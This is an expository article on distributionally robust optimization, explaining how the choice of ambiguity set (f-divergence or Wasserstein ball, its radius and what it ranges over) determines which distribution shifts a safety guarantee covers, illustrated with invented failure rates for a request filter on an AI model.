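# How the choice of ambiguity set decides which distribution shifts a safety guarantee covers

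## What a guarantee over a set of distributions promises

A distributionally robust guarantee is a proven bound on a system's average loss, or on how often it fails, that holds for every probability distribution in a set chosen before deployment. Researchers call this set an *ambiguity set*, and they call the study of decision-making with such sets *distributionally robust optimization*, or DRO. Ordinary testing measures performance only on the distribution that produced the test data. The distribution in deployment usually differs, because users change their habits or because someone finds a trick that works and shares it.

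The approach began in inventory theory in 1958, when Herbert Scarf asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. He chose the order with the best expected profit under the worst distribution that has that mean and variance. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (Das, Dhara and Natarajan, 2018) gives the full solution, in which the worst distribution puts all its weight on just two levels of demand. Critics found this unrealistic. *Likelihood Robust Optimization for Data-driven Problems* (2013) gives an example in which the two levels are 3 and 103. For decades, though, most work used *moment sets*, which fix means, variances and similar averages. Delage and Ye introduced the name "distributionally robust optimization" in 2010. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so a moment set always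 includes some implausible ones. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), this problem led researchers in the 2010s to use sets that contain every distribution near a reference distribution, usually that of the observed data. Some measured nearness with an f-divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. Others used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

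### The worst case over a set

Here is an example with invented numbers. A company runs a filter that reads each request to an AI model and either passes or blocks it. The filter fails when it passes a harmful request or blocks a harmless one. In testing, 90% of requests are ordinary, 9% are borderline and 1% are disguised, meaning they are harmful but written to look harmless. The filter fails on 0.1% of the ordinary requests, 2% of the borderline ones and 30% of the disguised ones. These groups contribute 0.09, 0.18 and 0.30 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which is 0.57%. The disguised requests therefore account for more than half of the failures, although they are only 1% of requests.

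The *loss* is a number attached to each case, larger when the result is worse. For the filter it is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is simply the failure rate. Write $\ell(Z)$ for the loss on a case $Z$, and $E_Q[\ell(Z)]$ for the average loss when cases arrive according to a distribution $Q$. The *nominal distribution* $\hat P$ stands at the centre of the set; here it is the test mix. Most modern sets are balls around that centre,

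$$\mathcal{U}_\delta = \{\,Q : D(Q,\hat P) \le \delta\,\},$$

where $D$ is some measure of the difference between two distributions and $\delta$ is the *radius*, the largest difference the set allows. The guaranteed figure is the worst-case expectation

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}_\delta} E_Q[\ell(Z)],$$

the highest average loss that any distribution in the set can produce. (The supremum, "sup", is the least number that none of these averages exceeds. It equals the maximum whenever a worst distribution exists.)

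Training adds an outer step around this formula, in which the designer searches for the model whose worst case is lowest. A certificate for a finished system needs only the inner step, which Kuhn and colleagues call "nature's subproblem". *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) calls the radius the "adversary budget". An imaginary opponent can pick any deployment distribution within $\delta$ of the set's centre, as measured by $D$. Two sets with the same centre but different measures can therefore allow quite different distributions, so comparing their radii alone doesn't show which is safer.

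Some guarantees directly limit the probability of failure. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) requires each of several constraints to hold with a stated probability under every distribution in the set, and notes that the worst distribution may differ between constraints. Similarly, if a company set separate limits on harmful requests passed and harmless requests blocked, the worst traffic for one limit would probably not be the worst for the other. The sum of the two bounds could therefore exceed the total failure rate under any single distribution in the set.

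Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place DRO between two extremes of how large the set can be. If the set contains only the true distribution, the worst case is the ordinary expected loss. If it contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, probabilities no longer matter and only the worst outcome counts. For the filter, the set of all mixtures of the three kinds of request gives a bound of 30%, which traffic made up entirely of disguised requests would reach. That bound is true but *vacuous*, meaning it is too weak to inform any decision about a filter that scored 0.57% in testing. A useful set has to be smaller, so it leaves out some distributions.

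### Inside the set and outside it

The bound applies to deployment if the deployment distribution belongs to the set, because its expected loss is then one of the averages that the supremum limits. The proof does not cover distributions outside the set. The only risk is therefore that the deployment distribution is outside it, and more careful mathematics later in the analysis does not reduce that risk.

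A set *covers* a shift when the shifted distribution lies inside it. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) gives the example of a demographic group whose share changes between training and deployment. A ball measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the f-divergences, contains the shifted distribution if its radius is at least the divergence between the shifted distribution and the original. To cover a range of group shares, the ball needs a radius at least as large as the largest divergence in that range. It then also contains every other distribution within that divergence, including many unrelated to demographics, and the bound has to hold for those too. The paper's own framework includes only the distributions in which the group's share varies and the data within each group stay the same.

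A guarantee from *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) illustrates the condition. On data like the calibration data, an error score stays within its tolerance with probability at least $1-\alpha$. On data from a shifted distribution, the probability is at least $1-\alpha-\rho$, provided that the shifted distribution is within $\rho$ of the original in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\rho$ at 3%, the guaranteed probability is 92%. Anyone who quotes the 92% for future data is assuming, as the theorem does, that the distribution of those data is within 3% of the calibration distribution in total variation.

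A distribution outside the set is not necessarily dangerous. If borderline and disguised requests disappeared, the filter's traffic would shift considerably, perhaps far enough to leave a small ball, but the failure rate would fall to 0.1%. The loss outside the set may be high or low, and the certificate provides no evidence of which.

Some results do reach past the edge, at the price of a further assumption. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, study systems trained against the worst case in a Wasserstein ball of radius $r$. They bound the excess loss at deployment, meaning the loss beyond the best achievable there, by a sum of three terms:

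- the distance from the deployment distribution to the nearest distribution in the ball, multiplied by a constant $L$ that caps how fast the loss can change as a data point moves;
- a penalty that grows with $r$, the cost of guarding against more;
- a remainder that does not depend on $r$.

Protection can therefore fade with distance instead of ending at the boundary. A larger radius shrinks the first term but increases the second, so enlarging the ball is not enough. Someone must still supply $L$ and the distance, and at launch nobody knows the distance to a distribution that has yet to appear. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible without information about the shift beyond the training sample.

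### Sampling error and real shift

An ambiguity set can protect a decision against overfitting or against distribution shift. The same formula serves both purposes, so it is easy to mistake a set that protects against overfitting for one that protects against shift. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, classify the ways data can mislead by where the mismatch arises. Overfitting comes from the mismatch between a finite sample and the unobserved source distribution it was drawn from. The sample's frequencies differ from the true ones by chance, and a decision tuned to the sample may rely on these chance patterns. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the source distribution and the deployment distribution. Both cause harm after the decision, when the finished system is used on new data, and DRO addresses both.

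Their scheme also includes contamination, where outliers or recording errors have spoiled the data before the decision is made. The analyst can try to undo this damage. Blanchet and colleagues show that in robust statistics the analyst therefore looks among the plausible clean versions of the data for the one that gives the lowest loss, rather than preparing for the worst distribution in a set. If graders had mislabelled part of the filter's test results, the company would need to repair the labels, and guarding against the worst distribution in a ball around the mislabelled sample would not do that. The two approaches are easy to confuse because, as Kuhn and colleagues report, Peter Huber coined "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods of dealing with outliers.

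For sampling error, success is measured by the coverage probability, which is the chance, over repeated draws of the sample, that the set contains the source distribution. More data bring the sample closer to the source, so the radius can shrink towards zero. If the filter's 0.57% came from 10,000 independent test requests, the usual 95% interval for the true rate under test conditions is about 0.42% to 0.72%. With a million requests, it is about 0.555% to 0.585%.

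Some ambiguity sets depend on the decision being evaluated. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) points out that such a set may contain the source distribution with high probability for each decision fixed in advance, yet fail to do so for a decision that an optimizer chose using the same sample. A team that tries fifty thresholds for its filter on the test data and keeps the one that looks best therefore needs a guarantee that holds for all fifty at once.

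More test data of the same kind will not protect against distribution shift. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification*, plot a year of daily demand for one drinking-water product. For each month, they compute a 95% confidence interval for the mean from the preceding month's data. The month's actual mean falls inside that interval in only 2 of 11 cases, and the same check for the variance succeeds in 1 of 11. If demand had been steady and independent from day to day, about nine of the 11 means should have fallen inside, rather than ten or eleven, because the later month's mean has sampling error too. This is a single product chosen to illustrate the problem, so the result does not show how often intervals become this unreliable. Liu and colleagues also prove a performance guarantee in which the part due to estimation error disappears as the sample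 grows, but the part due to distribution shift does not depend on the sample size.

Much of the theory addresses only sampling error. Li and colleagues observe that most existing generalization bounds for DRO need the radius to vanish as the sample grows, which in effect makes DRO a tool against overfitting rather than a method for handling substantial shifts. Applied work often wants one set to cover both sampling error and deployment shift. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies* justifies its ambiguity set on the grounds that the sample may approximate the true distribution poorly and may miss shifts at deployment. A single ball can cover both if it is large enough, but the way its radius was chosen usually shows which one it was meant to cover. If the formula for the radius contains only the sample size and a confidence level, the set is designed for sampling error, and any shift it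 happens to cover shrinks as the sample grows.

No such formula exists for a real shift. Blanchet and colleagues say the radius may then depend on the decision maker's attitude to risk as well as on the sample, and that choosing the set and its size is "not purely a statistical problem".

### What can change between testing and deployment

Shifts also differ in which part of the data moves. Split each case into an input $X$ and an outcome $Y$. The expected loss is then

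$$E_Q[\ell] = \sum_x Q(x)\,R_Q(x),$$

where $Q(x)$ is how often the input $x$ arrives and $R_Q(x)$ is the average loss when it does. An *X-shift* changes which inputs arrive and leaves the relation of outcome to input as it was. A *Y|X-shift* (read "Y given X") changes the outcome that goes with a given input, and so changes $R_Q(x)$.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) give an example from census data in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. A model trained in West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job is right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland may have more people of the kinds the model already found difficult, which would be an X-shift. The model's owners could then reweight the West Virginia data to resemble Maryland and refit. Or people with the same recorded characteristics may be employed at different rates in the two states,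 which would be a Y|X-shift. The old data may then be of little use until someone collects new labels or finds a variable that explains the difference. Cai and colleagues add that real shifts combine the two.

Their method has a separate term for kinds of people who were rare or absent in West Virginia. Formally this is still an X-shift, but an analyst can compare how the outcome relates to the input only for inputs that occur in both states. An input that never occurred in training has no earlier $R(x)$ to compare with and no training examples to reweight.

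The filter can encounter all of these. Let $X$ be the kind of request and $Y$ whether the filter fails on it, and consider three changes after launch. In Change A, instructions for disguising requests circulate online, and disguised requests rise to 5% of traffic while ordinary ones fall to 86%. In Change B, 1% of traffic moves from ordinary requests to a new kind that no test contained, and the filter fails on 60% of it. In Change C, the mix stays the same, but people have reworded their disguised requests, and the filter now fails on 60% of them.

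| Kind of request | Failure rate in testing | Share in testing | Share after Change A | Share after Change B | Share after Change C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 90% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Borderline | 2% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Disguised | 30% | 1% | 5% | 1% | 1% (failure rate now 60%) |
| New kind | none measured | 0% | 0% | 1% (failure rate 60%) | 0% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.57%** | **1.77%** | **1.17%** | **0.87%** |

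Even the mildest of these, Change C, puts the failure rate above the 0.72% at the top of the sampling interval from 10,000 tests.

Changes A and B are both X-shifts, but only B brings in an unfamiliar input. Change C looks like a Y|X-shift, because the same kind of request arrives as often as before but goes wrong twice as often. But that label depends on what $X$ records. Suppose the company logs the full text of each request and not just its kind. The filter is a fixed program, so it still treats any given text the same way, but new texts are arriving. Change C is then an X-shift with inputs that the test never contained. Cai and colleagues' method allows for this by letting any variable $Z$ computed from the data replace $X$, which changes the split between the two kinds of shift. Both descriptions of Change C are correct, but an ambiguity set over kinds of request differs from one over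 texts, and one may cover a change that the other leaves out.

Suppose that before launch the company obtained a certificate that the failure rate would stay below 2% for every distribution in its ambiguity set. After each of the three changes the rate is in fact below 2%, but this does not show that the certificate covered them, because the rate can also be below 2% for distributions outside the set. Coverage depends on how the company drew the set. The certificate covers Change A only if a mix with five times as many disguised requests lies within the set's radius. It covers Change B only if the set allows for a kind of request that has no test data, and Change C only if the set allows a familiar kind of request to fail more often than it did in the test.

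## The case for sets that reweight observed data

Whether a certificate covers Change A depends on how far the new mix of requests is from the test mix, and "far" needs a definition. An *f-divergence* (some authors write φ-divergence) averages a function of the probability ratio $w(z)=Q(z)/\hat P(z)$:

$$D_f(Q,\hat P)=\sum_z \hat P(z)\,f\big(w(z)\big).$$

The function $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$, so a distribution that leaves every probability unchanged is at distance zero. Since $E_Q[\ell]=E_{\hat P}[w\,\ell]$, choosing a distribution from the ball means assigning a weight $w$ to each tested case, with the weights averaging 1. This reweighting can make bad cases more common but cannot change the cases themselves.

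| Measure | $f(t)$ | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | $t\ln t$ | 0.041 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | $(t-1)^2$ | 0.162 | infinite |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Squared Hellinger | $\tfrac12(\sqrt t-1)^2$ | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Bounded ratio | 0 if $t\le 1/\alpha$, otherwise infinite | inside if $\alpha\le 0.2$ | outside for every $\alpha$ |

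The bounded-ratio set lets any case become up to $1/\alpha$ times as probable. Its worst case is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, known in finance as *conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR. When the filter's traffic is sorted by kind, the worst tenth consists of all the disguised and borderline requests, and the filter fails on 4.8% of them.

Authors scale these measures differently. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, halve the chi-squared divergence, which puts Change A at 0.081. A radius quoted without its formula could be on either scale.

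### The worst reweighting

In a KL ball, the worst distribution multiplies the probability of each case by an exponential of its loss. Statisticians call this *exponential tilting*:

$$Q_\beta(z)=\frac{\hat P(z)\,e^{\beta \ell(z)}}{M(\beta)},\qquad M(\beta)=E_{\hat P}\big[e^{\beta\ell}\big].$$

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derives this with a Lagrange multiplier. An identity from *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (2024) gives a shorter route. Split $\ln(Q/\hat P)$ into $\ln(Q/Q_\beta)$ and $\ln(Q_\beta/\hat P)$. The second part equals $\beta\ell-\ln M(\beta)$, so averaging over $Q$ gives

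$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,\hat P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q,Q_\beta)+\beta E_Q[\ell]-\ln M(\beta).$$

Because KL divergence is never negative, every $Q$ in a ball of radius $\delta$ satisfies $E_Q[\ell]\le(\delta+\ln M(\beta))/\beta$ for any positive $\beta$. If $\beta$ is chosen so that $Q_\beta$ lies exactly $\delta$ from the centre, $Q_\beta$ attains this bound, so no distribution in the ball has a higher average loss. The argument requires $M(\beta)$ to be finite, which it always is for a bounded loss such as a failure rate.

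For the smallest KL ball over request kinds that contains Change A, the tilt needs a $\beta$ of about 5.5, where the loss of each kind is its failure rate in testing. Before rescaling, the tilt multiplies the share of ordinary requests by 1.006, borderline requests by 1.12 and disguised requests by 5.3. The resulting mix is 85.5% ordinary, 9.5% borderline and 5.0% disguised, with a failure rate of 1.77%. Change A is almost this mix, so the certificate is nearly tight for Change A.

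For a chi-squared ball the answer is simpler still. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the loss under $\hat P$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$E_Q[\ell]-\mu=E_{\hat P}\big[(w-1)(\ell-\mu)\big]\le\sqrt{\delta}\,\sigma.$$

The opponent reaches this limit by making $w-1$ proportional to $\ell-\mu$, as long as no weight turns negative. Training against a small chi-squared ball is therefore the same as minimising the mean loss plus a penalty on the spread of the losses. For the filter, $\sigma$ across request kinds is 3.0 percentage points. A radius of 0.162, whose square root is 0.402, gives a limit of $0.57+0.402\times3.0$, or about 1.78%.

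Blanchet and colleagues state an approximate version for every $f$ that is smooth around 1. The penalty is $\sigma\sqrt{2\delta/f''(1)}$, with an error of order $\delta$, so the approximation is meant for small balls. In the KL ball above, it gives 1.44% instead of 1.77%, and adding Lam's next term, which accounts for skewness, gives 1.82%. Because the penalty grows with $\sqrt\delta$, cutting the radius to a quarter only halves it. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) therefore measures a decision's fragility by how much its worst-case loss rises per unit of $\sqrt\delta$.

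### What supporters value in these sets

The main argument for reweighting is that it can protect groups nobody has identified. Duchi and Namkoong mention speech recognisers that work well on average but badly for people with minority accents. If a group makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the tested population, no case can be more than $1/\alpha$ times as common in the group as in the population. Otherwise the group would contain more of that case than the whole population does. The bounded-ratio set with that $\alpha$ therefore contains the group's distribution and that of every other group at least as large. If a tenth of the filter's users send a different mix of requests, and the filter treats each kind of request as it did in testing, at most 4.8% of their requests go wrong.

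*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) builds its sets by reweighting observed data. The user sets a minimum group size below one half, and the opponent may then choose any larger group by its inputs. Duchi and Namkoong point out that, unlike other methods for hidden groups, theirs does not try to model who belongs to which group, and that it keeps the training problem convex whenever the loss is convex. They also describe the method as importance weighting without a known target, which suits a developer who cannot collect deployment data in advance.

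These sets also need no distance between inputs. Wasserstein sets require a ground cost, which measures how far apart two data points are, and there is no agreed ground cost for requests to an AI model. An f-divergence uses only probabilities. Lam lists being "transformation invariant" among the attractions of KL. If the company stores its requests in another file format, or measures their length in words instead of characters, every ratio $w(z)$ stays the same, and so do the ball and the bound, as long as the new encoding keeps different cases apart. An encoding that merges cases can reduce the divergence but not increase it, which matters for Change C below.

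The statistics are in good order too. For divergences whose $f$ grows like $t^k$ with $k>1$, Duchi and Namkoong write the worst case as a minimisation over a single threshold $\eta$:

$$\inf_\eta\Big\{\eta+c\,\big(E_{\hat P}[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}]\big)^{1/k_*}\Big\},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1},$$

where $c$ grows with the radius and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. Only losses above the threshold count, so protection against reweighting and good performance on the hardest cases are the same thing. Chi-squared has $k=2$, and CVaR is the limiting case $k_*=1$ with $c=1/\alpha$. Duchi and Namkoong prove that the excess worst-case loss of a model trained on $n$ samples shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ when $k\ge2$ and like $n^{-1/k_*}$ when $k$ is smaller, up to a logarithm, and that no method can do substantially better. At $k=1.5$ the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times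 the data instead of four. A smaller $k$ makes a larger ball at the same radius, and this is its price.

Duchi and Namkoong make more modest claims about the method than some of its users do. They leave open how best to choose $f$ and the radius, and they say the method does not automatically beat ordinary training under shifts other than the worst one.

### Kinds of request, or kinds and outcomes

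The 1.77% bound uses a ball of distributions over request kinds, with the failure rate of each kind fixed at its tested value. Change C doubles the failure rate for disguised requests, so no such ball contains this change, however large the radius.

The company could instead draw the ball over pairs of kind and outcome. Change C then has a very small divergence of 0.0019, which is the 1% share of disguised requests multiplied by the divergence between a 60% and a 30% failure rate. The smallest joint KL ball that contains Change C gives a bound of about 1.1%, compared with an actual rate of 0.87%.

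But a company that wants to cover Change A as well needs the radius of 0.041, which gives a bound of about 3.9% over pairs. The opponent can now increase the weight on failures directly. In the worst distribution, the filter fails on 75% of disguised requests, 12% of borderline ones and 0.7% of ordinary ones. Covering changed outcomes more than doubles the bound, and the divergence does not favour a plausible change such as Change C over a general deterioration.

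The 3.9% bound depends only on the radius and the overall failure rate in testing, whatever kinds of request the failures came from. Every failure has a loss of 1 and every success a loss of 0, so the tilt raises the weight of all failures by one factor and lowers the weight of all successes by another. A second filter that failed on 0.57% of every kind would get the same 3.9%, although no change in the mix of kinds could raise its failure rate. A ball over kinds would give the first filter a bound of 1.77% and the second a bound of 0.57%.

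The ball over kinds of request loses this advantage if the log is detailed enough. Suppose the company records the full text of each request, and the text determines whether the request is harmful. The filter then either always fails on a given text or never does, so reweighting texts is the same as reweighting outcomes, and the bound returns to 3.9%.

### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

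In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) turned this oddity into the best-known objection to f-divergence sets in classification. They prove three results about training against a ball of joint distributions over inputs and labels.

- If the loss is the error rate itself, ranking classifiers by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error, as long as the worst case is below 100%.
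- In practice training uses a smoother substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss. With common substitutes, a differentiable $f$, the exact data distribution and a model class containing every measurable function, the robust problem has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the *training* distribution.
- With finite data and a limited model that outputs a single number, any point where robust training can come to rest is also a resting point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss reacts more strongly to outliers.

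Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the second result needs strong assumptions, but the first needs almost none and applies directly to anyone who selects among finished classifiers by their worst-case error in a joint ball. The certificates remain true, but selecting by them leads to the same classifier as ordinary testing. The objection is weaker in regression, where training and deployment use the same loss. Hu and colleagues accept that the steeper loss may bring real robustness there, though they warn about outliers.

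They trace the problem to the opponent's freedom to weight every data point separately. They propose letting only the shares of chosen categories change, while the data within each category stays fixed. The user supplies the categories, which might be class labels, subtypes of a class, or the times and places of collection. A ball over request kinds has this form, which is why it could distinguish the two filters. This approach gives up part of what attracted supporters, since someone must now name the categories.

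Hu and colleagues tested all three methods with linear models on eight datasets, using a KL radius of 0.5. On the *adult* dataset, ordinary training had an error of 15.3% and unrestricted robust training 15.4%. Under the worst change in class shares, both had an error of 30.4%. The restricted method had a higher ordinary error, 18.7%, but its worst-case error was only 19.1%. This test favours the restricted method because it applies exactly the kind of shift that method was trained for. The almost identical results of the other two methods are more informative, and they agree with the theory. On other datasets, the unrestricted method often did worse than ordinary training, which Hu and colleagues attribute to outliers.

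### Rare events

The choice of $f$ hardly affected the filter's bound over kinds, but it matters far more for rare events. Suppose one request in a million under the nominal distribution causes a severe failure. For each measure, the table uses the smallest ball that contains Change A. It gives the filter's bound over the three tested kinds and the highest probability of the severe failure in a ball of the same size.

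| Smallest ball containing Change A | Bound on the filter's failure rate | Highest probability of the one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded ratio, $\alpha=0.2$ | 2.45% | 0.0005% |
| Chi-squared, 0.162 | 1.78% | 0.04% |
| KL, 0.041 | 1.77% | 0.54% |
| Squared Hellinger, 0.008 | 1.77% | 1.6% |
| Total variation, 0.04 | 1.77% | 4.0% |

The largest value in the last column is 8,000 times the smallest. A team that compared these sets only on everyday failures would see little reason to prefer one over another.

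In *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) derive how fast the worst-case probability of a large loss falls when losses have no upper limit. They assume that under the nominal model the probability of a loss above $x$ falls roughly like $x^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the *tail index*. In a chi-squared ball of any radius, the worst-case index is $\beta/2$. With $\beta=2$, a loss ten times larger is a hundred times rarer under the nominal model but only ten times rarer in the worst case. In a KL ball, the worst-case probability falls extremely slowly, like $1/(\beta\ln x)$. For f-divergences whose $f$ grows at most linearly, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the worst-case probability levels off at a positive constant.

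For chi-squared and KL, then, the guarantee about extreme losses depends on the tail of the model at the centre of the ball. If that model makes disasters too rare, the ball does too, to a degree that depends on $f$. Birghila and colleagues illustrate this with 2,167 Danish fire-insurance claims from the 1980s, whose fitted tail index is 2.03. They use a power divergence with $f$ growing like $t^{2.86}$, which lowers the worst-case index to about 1.3. The resulting bounds are only slightly more cautious than the usual 95% confidence intervals, partly because Birghila and colleagues chose the exponent to match the end of the confidence interval for the tail.

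### Outcomes the test never produced

If the one-in-a-million event had probability zero under the nominal distribution, its worst-case probability in the KL and chi-squared balls would also be zero. The *support* of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability. $Q$ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to $\hat P$ when it gives no probability to anything outside the support of $\hat P$.

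The ratio $w$ divides by zero outside the support, so the definition has to be extended. In the usual extension, given by Kuhn and colleagues, new outcomes with total probability $s$ add $s\cdot\lim_{t\to\infty}f(t)/t$ to the divergence. For KL and chi-squared the limit is infinite, so no ball of finite radius contains a distribution with any new outcome. For total variation and squared Hellinger, as scaled here, the limit is one half, so new outcomes add only $s/2$. Change B is therefore outside every KL ball of finite radius but only 0.01 away in total variation.

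Much of the literature nevertheless uses what Kuhn and colleagues call *restricted* sets, which rule out new outcomes whichever divergence is used. The restriction makes computation easier, since the opponent only has to weight a finite list of observed cases, but it also changes the guarantee. In a restricted total variation ball of radius 0.01, the opponent does best by turning 1% of traffic from ordinary into disguised requests, which gives a bound of 0.87%. In the unrestricted ball, the opponent can move the same 1% to a new kind of request on which the filter always fails, which gives a bound of 1.57%. Change B produces 1.17%, so only the unrestricted guarantee covers it, even though both certificates would be labelled "total variation, radius 0.01".

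Increasing the radius of a KL set over the three known kinds of request does not make it cover the new kind. Once the radius passes 4.6, the set contains every mix of the known kinds, and the bound on the failure rate stays at 30%. But the filter would fail 60% of the time if the new kind made up all traffic.

Supporters have a partial answer. Duchi and Namkoong centre their set on the source distribution and use the sample only to estimate the worst case. The set can therefore cover an outcome that the test missed, provided it was possible at the source. Suppose the new kind already made up one request in 100,000 when the company ran its test. A sample of 10,000 would miss it nine times out of ten, but Change B would be at a KL divergence of about 0.06 from the source, so the set would cover that change. The company would still have no test result for the new kind from which to calculate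 the worst case.

Allowing new outcomes creates a different problem. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) observe in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that some divergences, such as KL with its arguments reversed, let a fixed amount of probability that depends only on the radius move to any outcome, however extreme. They attribute this and other defects to divergences having no notion of closeness between outcomes, which is also why supporters don't have to choose a distance.

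Their example uses the grey levels of a photograph. A poor camera has lost some contrast, so the observed histogram is a slightly squeezed copy of the true one. The KL divergence from the observed histogram is 5.05 for the true histogram but only 2.33 for the histogram of a photograph too dark to make out. Any KL ball around the observed histogram that contains the true one therefore also contains the dark one. This happens because KL divergence compares the histograms at each grey level separately, so a pixel that moves to the neighbouring shade counts as no closer than one that turns black.

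## The case for sets that move data by a chosen distance

A Wasserstein distance measures how far pixels' shades must move to turn one histogram into another. Restoring the lost contrast takes short moves, while darkening the whole picture takes long ones, so the true photograph correctly ranks as closer to the observed one. Gao and Kleywegt calculate a Wasserstein distance of 30.7 from the observed histogram to the true one and 84.0 to the dark one. A Wasserstein ball around the observed histogram with a radius between those two numbers contains the true histogram and excludes the dark one, which no KL ball around it can do.

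### Plans for moving probability

The designer of a Wasserstein set first chooses a *ground cost* $c(z,z')$, which sets the penalty for moving a data point from $z$ to $z'$. If the points are grey levels, the cost can be the difference between them. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) lets the cost be infinite for some pairs, which forbids those moves.

A *coupling* is a plan for turning one distribution into another. Formally, it is a joint distribution $\pi$ of pairs $(Z,Z')$ in which $Z$ follows $\hat P$ and $Z'$ follows $Q$, so that $\pi(z,z')$ is the amount of probability that travels from $z$ to $z'$. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is the cost of the cheapest plan:

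$$W_p(\hat P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\,E_\pi\big[c(Z,Z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The Wasserstein distance of order 1 averages how far the probability moves, so moving 1% of it by ten units counts the same as moving 10% by one unit. Higher orders give long moves more weight. The infinite order counts only the longest move, so a radius of $\delta$ lets every point move by up to $\delta$ but no further. This matches the usual concern about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a model. Raising the order never shortens the distance between two distributions, so at the same radius a higher order gives a smaller set.

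Total variation belongs to this family as well as to the f-divergences. Kuhn and colleagues show that it is the order-1 Wasserstein distance when any two different points are defined to be 1 apart.

### Putting a price on the opponent's budget

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, many of them with outcomes that the test never produced. A dual formula replaces the search through all of them with a search for one number, $\lambda$:

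$$\sup_{W_p(\hat P,Q)\le\delta}E_Q[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\delta^p+E_{\hat P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big(\ell(z')-\lambda\,c(Z,z')^p\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of transport. For each tested case $Z$, the opponent picks the destination $z'$ with the highest loss after subtracting the penalty for moving there, which is zero if the case stays put. The expectation averages the results over the tested cases. The term $\lambda\delta^p$ is the penalty for using the whole transport budget. The formula overstates the worst case if $\lambda$ is too low, because the opponent's moves then use more transport than the budget allows, or if $\lambda$ is too high, because the budget term is then too large. The minimum lies between the two.

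It is easy to see why the right-hand side is an upper bound. For any $Q$ in the ball, take the cheapest plan and write

$$E_Q[\ell]=E_\pi\big[\ell(Z')-\lambda c(Z,Z')^p\big]+\lambda E_\pi\big[c(Z,Z')^p\big].$$

The last term is at most $\lambda\delta^p$, and letting the opponent choose the best destination for each case can only increase the other term. Gao and Kleywegt prove that, with the best $\lambda$, the resulting upper bound equals the worst-case expected loss for any order and any nominal distribution, under mild continuity conditions. The loss must also grow no faster than the $p$th power of the distance. With order 1 and a loss that grows quadratically without limit, the worst case is infinite at every positive radius.

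When a set built around a sample of $N$ cases contains a worst distribution, at least one such distribution moves each case to a single destination, except for at most one case that it splits between two. An engineer can therefore list the altered cases and ask whether they could really occur.

### What supporters value in these sets

Supporters most often cite the set's ability to include inputs that are near the tested ones but not among them. In Gao and Kleywegt's example, a system costs money while it is on and earns one unit for each arrival during that time. The plan that does best on recorded arrivals switches the system on only at the recorded instants, so it earns nothing if the next arrivals come a moment later. Reweighting the records would not reveal this flaw, because every reweighted arrival still comes at a recorded instant. In a small simulation with ten recorded histories,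 a plan robust over a Wasserstein ball came close to the best plan for the true process.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. It uses the Wasserstein distance for a similar reason, calling it a more geometrically intuitive measure of how far the tasks have shifted.

According to Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, slight changes in wording, format or language can cause surprisingly large failures in language models, especially on problems that take several steps. This is a good reason to cover nearby inputs, but it also means the loss can rise steeply over a short distance, which weakens any bound over a Wasserstein ball. Jin and colleagues use an f-divergence set, defined over the losses on segments of a model's response. Their method scores 4.4 percentage points higher on the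 mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and 2.7 points higher on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench than the same training without the robust set. Moving data points is therefore not the only way to improve performance under such changes.

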